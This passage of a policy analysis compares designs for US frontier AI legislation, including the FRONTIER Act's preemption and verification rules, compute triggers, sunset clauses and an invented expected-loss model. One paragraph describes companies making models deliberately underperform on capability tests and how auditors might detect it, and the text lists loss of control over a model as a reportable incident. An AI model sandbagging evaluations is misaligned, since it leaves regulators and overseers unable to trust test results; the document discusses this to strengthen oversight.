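|---|---|---|
| State laws it overrides | Any law specifically regulating AI development | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |
| End of federal safety duties | After three years | No end date |
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
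| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Permanent | None |

The narrower scope addresses much of Bullock's criticism. He had argued that Congress should override state laws issue by issue, and only where it supplied a federal rule on the same issue. The summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes section 9 that way and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

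But Bullock also worried that the deal could lock in a framework written for 2026 indefinitely, and removing the expiry date makes that more likely. Under the June draft, companies would have had to return to Congress in 2029 to keep state laws preempted, but the July bill removes that need. When the sponsors announced the July bill, they praised a single national standard but gave no reason for making the preemption permanent.

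The bill also has no clause ending the preemption if a court strikes down the transparency duties. Developers could argue that forced disclosure violates their freedom of speech, and courts presume that the rest of a law survives when they strike down one part. If the challenge succeeded, states would still be barred from replacing the lost duties, and the bar would now be permanent. Making the preemption depend on the duties, as proposed above for the June draft, would fix this. The condition should go in section 9 itself, to leave a judge less to interpret.

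Triggers also changed during negotiations. According to ITIF's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation urged the sponsors to adopt an adjustable compute threshold. The July bill has one, but it can only be raised. The revenue threshold for a licensed verifier rose from $500 million a year to an average of about $1.7 billion, and the sponsors also added the spending test.

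In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission suggested a different kind of trigger, under which some duties in the EU's AI Act would start only after the Commission had confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready. The Act had set start dates of August 2, 2026 for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as toys, but the standards that companies needed were running late. Under the proposal, the duties would have started six months after confirmation for high-risk uses, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest, and twelve months after confirmation for products, and by August 2, 2028 at the latest.

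Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, dropped the condition and made those two latest dates the start dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but not around a decision the Commission might take in any month. However, the duties now can't start earlier even if good standards are ready. If the Commission had been able to confirm the standards on December 1, 2026, the rules for hiring systems would have started in June 2027, six months earlier than they now will.

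The backstop was still the best part of the proposal. A trigger based on readiness gives anyone who dislikes the duties a reason to delay the preparations, and a latest date limits how long they can postpone the duties. The FRONTIER Act needs a latest date for its licensed verifiers because it sets no deadline for licensing them. Congress could set it at two years after enactment and, if no licensed auditor existed by then, let an unlicensed one do the work, though less well.

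### What could stall a US law in 2027

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and records no action since. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then control the agenda. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top that agenda. But the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, as DLA Piper reported, and has been preparing its own framework. Unions rejected the draft outright, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found that industry and civil society groups opposed it too.

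Stronger Democratic bills could therefore replace the compromise but lack the votes to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In June 2026, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

A trigger could make a bill easier to sign by letting it start with reports and audits and reserve stronger powers for a higher level of capability. Republicans might accept a power that wouldn't apply for a year or two. But a future Congress can easily repeal a power that nobody has used, as happened with Medicare's payment board.

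President Trump may also object to the FRONTIER Act because Section 8 would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. His administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, and he may not want to give up that freedom. Companies support Section 8 because it would take that freedom away. One possible compromise would let the president use other powers for up to 30 days while the Secretary of Commerce prepares an order. That would preserve a fast response but allow up to a month of the improvised action that Section 8 aims to prevent.

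Rival drafts could use up the time left to pass a law. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a legal duty to design AI with the goal of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. By mid-September they had not published the text, and Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation to work on child safety. In January, Thune will lose control of the Senate floor and Cruz will lose his committee chair.

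Anthropic has also circulated a draft AI safety bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators under the bill would need no license, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

These drafts disagree about who tests models and who can stop them, but Congress can pass the parts with wider support without settling that. A short bill with incident reporting, whistleblower protection and money for the standards center would give the government evidence while that debate continued. It would need to leave state laws alone, since it would put so little in their place. Its weakness is that it would give companies nothing in return, and they want preemption of state laws most.

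A law that passes could still stall for lack of money. The June draft authorized money for its standards center and let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers. The FRONTIER Act appropriates no money, and its only fees, charged to large developers, cover only the cost of keeping a register of them. The Under Secretary would therefore have no dedicated funds to license verifiers or review incident reports.

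The Secretary of Commerce would appoint that official, and Bullock notes that the present secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been sceptical of AI safety concerns. An unwilling department could weaken the law just by working slowly. Companies would still have to publish frameworks, hire annual auditors and release transparency reports even if the agency had no staff, but the licensed verifiers, minimum standards and emergency orders all depend on officials acting.

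State attorneys general are meant to be a second line of enforcement. They could sue for the same penalties, but only after opting in under procedures that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, companies could argue that no state had validly opted in. Letting states opt in by letter would remove that obstacle. Congress could provide funding through a fixed appropriation and wider fees, but that wouldn't make an unwilling secretary spend the money.

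## Comparing the designs on four paths of AI progress

Lawmakers have to choose a design without knowing how AI will develop. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, suggest judging proposals by their underlying assumptions, so that governments can act now and still change course later. This section applies that approach in a numerical example. The inputs are invented and the totals are not forecasts, but the arithmetic shows which assumptions favour each design.

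### Four designs over six years

Each year in which heavy duties, such as continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, are in force without the danger they address counts as a loss of 1 unit. A year with the danger but without the duties counts as a loss of g, which starts at 10. A year with both counts as no loss, on the assumption that the duties work and justify the burden they impose.

| Path | Probability | Years when the danger is present |
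|---|---|---|
| Plateau: capability stops rising for good | 0.30 | None |
| Slowdown: progress stalls, then resumes | 0.30 | 5 and 6 |
| Steady growth | 0.25 | 2 to 6 |
| Small models: the danger comes from models below the compute threshold | 0.15 | 4 to 6 |

A permanent law keeps the duties in force throughout. It wastes 6 units on the plateau, 4 in the slowdown, 1 under steady growth and 3 on the small-model path, so its expected cost is

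0.30 × 6 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 3.7

A compute trigger costs nothing until it fires, and the duties start half a year after the danger appears. That delay costs 5 in the slowdown and 5 under steady growth. On the small-model path the trigger never fires, so three years of danger cost 30:

0.30 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 30 = 7.25

Under the sunset clause, the duties start at once and expire after year 3. Congress renews them with a probability of 0.8 under steady growth, when it can see AI improving, and 0.3 on the other three paths. In the slowdown, the duties waste 3 units before they expire. Renewal wastes 1 more in year 4, while a lapse adds 20 because the country is unprotected in years 5 and 6. The average for the slowdown is therefore 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 20 = 17.3. The same method gives 3.9 for the plateau, 7 for steady growth and 24 for small models. The expected cost across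 the four paths is 11.7.

The combined design has permanent reporting duties, which cost 0.1 a year on every path, and the same trigger for heavy duties. A regulator can also designate dangerous models below the compute threshold, which takes a year on the small-model path:

0.6 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 10 = 4.85

| Path | Permanent | Trigger | Sunset clause | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
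| Plateau | 6 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Slowdown | 4 | 5 | 17.3 | 5.6 |
| Steady growth | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Small models | 3 | 30 | 24 | 10.6 |
| Expected cost | 3.7 | 7.25 | 11.7 | 4.85 |

More than 60% of the trigger's expected loss comes from the small-model path, although that path is the least likely. Designation cuts the expected loss on that path by 3 units, five times the total cost of the reporting duties. The largest part of the sunset clause's expected loss comes from the slowdown path, because Congress usually lets the duties lapse a year before the danger arrives.

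### What changes the ranking

With these inputs, the permanent law has the lowest loss, at 3.7 regardless of g. The trigger's loss is 0.725g and the combined design's is 0.6 + 0.425g, so both could fall below 3.7 if missing safeguards did less harm.

| g | Permanent | Trigger | Sunset clause | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.25 | 11.7 | 4.85 |
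| 20 | 3.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 9.1 |

The trigger beats the permanent law if g is below about 5.1, and the combined design beats it if g is below about 7.3. The combined design beats the trigger alone if g is above 2. With the assumed renewal chances, the sunset clause does worse than the trigger at every value of g.

The value of g depends on both how bad the danger is and how well the duties work. If the duties prevented only half the harm, the other half would occur under every design, and g would effectively be 5. The combined design would then have the lowest total losses.

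Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds that whether rules to slow frontier AI can work depends on a similar unknown. In Gan's model, a regulator must promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year before it knows how productive safety research is. At the best-guess productivity, a lab that used all its computing power for safety would need at least 17 months to make its final model safe enough, and it has at most 30. Both promises can therefore hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the best guess. Gan's inputs are also judgments rather than measurements, taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

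Gan also points out that each kind of rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A risk ceiling fixes the danger but not the delay, while a rule on how companies divide their computing power fixes development dates but not the danger. Similarly, a permanent law keeps protection constant, but its wasted cost ranges from 1 to 6. A trigger avoids that waste, but the harm ranges from 0 to 30.

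The sunset clause's performance depends as much on renewal as on g. If Congress renews with the same probability r on every path, the clause's loss is 20.5 − 16.8r. At g = 10, it beats the trigger only if r is at least 79%, and the combined design only if r is at least 93%. Both figures look optimistic given how often popular American security laws have lapsed.

But if Congress knew at the end of year 3 which path it was on, it would renew the duties on every path except the plateau. The sunset clause would then have a loss of only 2.8, lower than any other design. This is the best argument for expiry dates, but it depends on Congress telling a plateau from a slowdown while the two look alike. Each time it mistook a slowdown for a plateau, it would drop the duties and leave two years of danger without protection, a loss of 19 units. If it made that mistake more than about one time in six,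 the permanent law would again have the lower loss.

A drafter can do more about delay. If the combined design's heavy duties started three months after the danger appeared instead of six, its cost would fall from 4.85 to about 3.5, slightly below the permanent law's. This is another reason for the three-month limit suggested earlier. A low threshold could even start the duties before the danger appeared, which adds much less to the cost than starting late. Starting them half a year early would reduce the total to about 2.4, provided that the lower threshold didn't also trigger the duties during a plateau.

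Someone who thinks a plateau is more likely will also prefer conditional duties. If the other three paths keep their relative odds and g stays at 10, the combined design beats the permanent law once a plateau is at least 42% likely, and the bare trigger beats it at 56%. Given the pace of AI progress at the end of 2026, a higher probability of steady growth seems easier to defend than a higher probability of a plateau, and that favours the permanent law.

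### What the example leaves out

Expected cost may be the wrong standard for a danger that could be irreversible. Someone who wants to limit the worst outcome would compare the highest cost of each design: 6 for the permanent law, 10.6 for the combined design, 30 for the trigger, and 33 for a sunset clause that Congress fails to renew on the small-model path. The permanent law is clearly the best by that standard. But the example treats every unprotected year as equally bad, whereas a real catastrophe could happen in the first month or not at all.

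In the example, learning occurs only in the case of perfectly informed renewal. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies learning about a technology both by using it more and by waiting. Using it more is risky because the expansion may be hard to undo, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper proves that a cap on how fast the technology can expand, updated as the regulator learns, gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

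That result supports adjustable thresholds over fixed ones. But the regulator in the model wants what is best for society and can enforce a cap, and Congress does not reliably meet either condition. The model's rule also limits the technology itself, whereas audits and reports mostly make its risks easier to see.

The example also leaves out the possibility that Congress repeals the trigger before it fires, as it did with Medicare's payment board. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering, but warns that a government waiting for that point might change its mind. People might also not agree that AI had reached that point until it had passed more dangerous ones. If there were a 10% chance that the heavy duties and the designation power were repealed before anyone used them, the combined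 design's cost would rise from 4.85 to about 6.7. Congress could also repeal the duties in a permanent law, and companies already paying to comply with them would have more reason to seek repeal.

The danger doesn't appear, recede and then return on any of the four paths, so the example doesn't test the rules for switching duties off. It also leaves out false alarms and the possibility that duties slow development. Gan distinguishes the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of living with the current one. Slower development doesn't change the first risk but prolongs the second, so a rule that delays new models reduces the total risk only if safeguards improve during the delay.

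### The combined design, clause by clause

A statute could combine the designs as follows. The dates assume that a president signs it in 2027.

| Clause | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, incident reports, record-keeping, whistleblower protection | At once, for developers with a model above 10^25 operations or $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Never |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | When a developer exceeds a higher level of either compute or spending | After two quiet years below a separate off level |
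| Licensed verification and minimum standards for frameworks | When a large developer's model reaches a stated danger level in the tests | As above, or at the end of 2033 unless extended |
| Designation of a model or company below the thresholds | When the regulator publishes a finding | After one year, unless the regulator makes a new finding |
| Preemption of matching state laws | When each matching federal duty starts | At the end of 2029, with no automatic extension |

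The permanent part gives the government the information that every other clause depends on. It would affect few companies, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), a comparable rule, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. Incident reports and whistleblower claims would add to that burden, so the example's figure of a tenth of the cost of heavy duties may be about right.

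The contents of the reports matter more than their number. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes that each company confidentially disclose every quarter how far it has automated its own AI research and how well people oversee that work, and report material changes within four business days. These disclosures would suit the permanent part of the law, which should also require developers to report their compute totals, development spending and main test scores.

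Vague definitions could weaken even simple reporting rules. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents were serious enough to report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this trouble by listing four kinds of event, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. A statute should include such a list and let the regulator add to it.

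Compute and spending determine only who has to test, and exceeding the threshold for either is enough. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in Transformer, defends this use of compute as a first filter and argues that tests for actual danger should determine what a company may release. The heavy duties apply only to large developers with a bad test result. Less burdensome precautions, such as tighter security, should start as soon as tests cannot rule out the danger.

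Companies might make their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training a model further on the tested skill and by using AI to review the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also suggests keeping some tests private. The law should give the regulator enough access to companies' models and research to run these checks.

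When the regulator designates a small model, its finding should include the danger and the evidence, and the company should have a right to reply before the heavy duties start. Some of the evidence could come from licensed verifiers. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act requires a verifier who decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A similar referral could alert the regulator to small models that a large developer has distilled from its bigger ones.

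The heavy duties expire because nobody knows what rules the world will need once very capable AI is common. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects that the period after the transition to advanced AI may call for a completely different system, either broader or much lighter. An expiry date at the end of 2033 makes Congress consider that question. The date also falls after the example's six years, so it adds nothing to the figure of 4.85.

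Since Congress may simply fail to vote, the statute needs a default:

"If Congress has not voted on renewal by the expiry date, this title continues for one year, and for each year after that, until the Center publishes a finding that no listed indicator has risen during the previous two years."

This goes further than the single one-year extension proposed earlier because it lasts as long as AI keeps improving. The listed indicators should include capability scores and automated research as well as compute, and a rise should count only if it exceeds measurement error. Congress could still end the duties at any time by passing a bill.

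Adding this kind of extension to the example's sunset clause would reduce its cost from 11.7 to about 7.1, if the indicators were rising at the end of year 3 on the steady-growth and small-model paths. Most of the remaining cost would come from the slowdown path, where the indicators would be flat on the expiry date. To cover that case, the duties should become dormant instead of disappearing, and restart if the indicators cross the threshold again within, say, five years. If they restarted half a year after the danger returned, the cost would fall to about 3.9, almost as low as the permanent law's.

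### Objections to the combined design

The most obvious objection to the combined design is its complexity. Every threshold, off level and finding gives lawyers something to dispute, and even the simpler FRONTIER Act has drafting mistakes. In the example, even with a delay of only three months, the combined design beats the permanent law by about 0.2 units over six years. If the extra complexity cost companies and the government as little as 0.04 units a year, that advantage would vanish.

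The complexity would at least fall on companies that can afford lawyers. The definitions would exclude most developers, and a small lab above the lower threshold would only have to register and report. But the regulator would have to run the whole system, and it might not manage. The Institute for Security and Technology found this weakness in a proposed framework that requires government tests before release but lets a developer go ahead if the testers miss a deadline, so models could be released untested if the agency lacks capacity. A legislature that doesn't expect to fund a capable regulator should choose a simpler law.

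People also worry about giving so much power to an agency. Winter and Bullock accept that this can raise constitutional problems and that agencies answer less directly to voters than legislatures do. In a shorter version of their argument for the magazine AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) describes the libertarian fear that a government given this power will imagine reasons to use it, and admits that nobody can promise it won't misuse the authority. The AI Futures Project notes that a compute limit would apply equally to every frontier company, while a judgment about a company's riskiness could be used to punish one the government dislikes.

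Winter and Bullock reply that numbers fixed in statute become outdated too quickly. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, months after legislators passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An earlier version of the bill let a regulator update the definition. Legislators probably added the dollar figure to reassure startups.

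The DeepSeek figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, so the comparison exaggerates how far costs had fallen. The general point still holds, and a drafter can limit the power without giving it up. One-year designations, court review and the factor-of-ten limit proposed earlier would all help against an agency that overreaches. They would not help against an agency that refuses to act, so the testing and reporting duties should start without any decision by an official.

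Legal uncertainty is harder to answer. A company just below a threshold can't be sure what it will owe next year, and even a covered company may not know what counts as compliance. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, has verifiers judge whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, since one might expect far greater medical benefits than the other.

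Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, think some regulatory uncertainty is worth accepting for now. Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They would begin with broad principles and close oversight, build up the regulator's expertise, and add detailed rules as safety practices mature. They acknowledge that this assumes frontier developers can cope with the uncertainty.

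That assumption is fair for a company with billions in revenue but not for a startup facing designation. A statute could let any developer ask in advance whether it will owe the heavy duties. The regulator would have to answer within 60 days, and the answer would bind it for a year if the facts don't change. The regulator should also publish current indicator levels every quarter so that companies can see when a threshold is near.

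### The case for simple permanent transparency

A legislature could enact only the permanent part of the design. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* comes fairly close to this. It would require large developers to write and follow a plan for reducing catastrophic risks before they deploy a model, and would exempt startups.

This approach imposes duties light enough that a wrong guess about AI's future does little damage, and Congress wouldn't need to renew them. Public reports let academics and campaign groups look for problems the government has missed, while confidential ones can include details that would help a competitor or a criminal if published. Winter and Bullock, who favour both kinds, argue that such policies are more politically realistic than strict regulation. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws of this type.

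Transparency doesn't make a dangerous model safe, however, so its value depends on how people respond to what they learn. Suppose Congress brings heavy duties into force w years after the danger appears, where w is no more than two. The danger appears on paths with a combined probability of 0.70, so at g = 10 the expected harm is 7w. Reporting adds 0.6, which it would offset by speeding up the response by about a month. That seems easy to achieve.

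It would be much harder for transparency alone to beat the combined design. Its score would be lower than the combined design's 4.85 only if Congress had the heavy duties in force within about seven months of the danger appearing. California took a year to replace its vetoed bill with a lighter one. Someone can still reasonably prefer transparency alone if they trust legislators to move faster in an emergency, or if they think heavy duties don't work well enough to be worth preparing.

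### The case for waiting

Others would pass no AI-specific law yet. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) borrows the concept of a real option from finance, where a company can gain by keeping the right to invest later instead of investing now. A government that waits keeps a similar right to regulate once it knows more. Rinehart adds that the government would hardly be idle while it waited, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long.

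*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) makes the fullest case against legislating early. New technologies from the printing press to video games have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson argues that the resulting laws often lock in early designs, that large companies help write them, and that agencies then find them too cumbersome to update. Meanwhile, courts can apply the general law of fraud, contract and negligence to AI, as they have to earlier inventions. Winter and Bullock want the government to start preparing now, but even they give a supporting example, a detailed 1992 law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

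Waiting causes no loss on a plateau, and the bare trigger is the only other design that does as well. Averaged over all four paths, the expected loss from waiting is again 7 units for each year Congress takes to respond. If Congress responds in one year, waiting does slightly better than the compute trigger, because Congress can react to dangerous small models that a fixed threshold misses. If Dickinson is right that premature rules are worse than they look, and heavy duties waste 2 units a year instead of 1, the permanent law's expected loss would be 7.4, so waiting with a one-year response would beat it too.

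But a two-year response costs 14, more than the sunset clause. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. The Democratic victories in November may change that, though a new law will still need the president's signature or a veto-proof majority. Passing a law is only part of the delay. Winter and Bullock estimate that recruiting experts, arranging secure tests and setting up ways to share information take years.

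A different weakness of general law is that it works mainly by making people pay for harm after they cause it. That suits fraud and defamation, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Rinehart answers that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. If so, someone has to collect information about the most capable models, and companies won't always volunteer it. A reporting law keeps nearly all of the option Rinehart wants to preserve and helps Congress know when to use it.

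Dickinson could reply that reporting rules can also become hard to change and attract lobbyists, and legislators' trouble defining a frontier model supports that. The disagreement then depends on how much harm a late law would do. In the example, waiting with a one-year response beats the combined design only if g is below about 2.2, meaning that a year without needed safeguards is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a year with unneeded ones. That may be true of chatbots that give poor legal advice, but it is much harder to believe of models that could help someone make a biological weapon.
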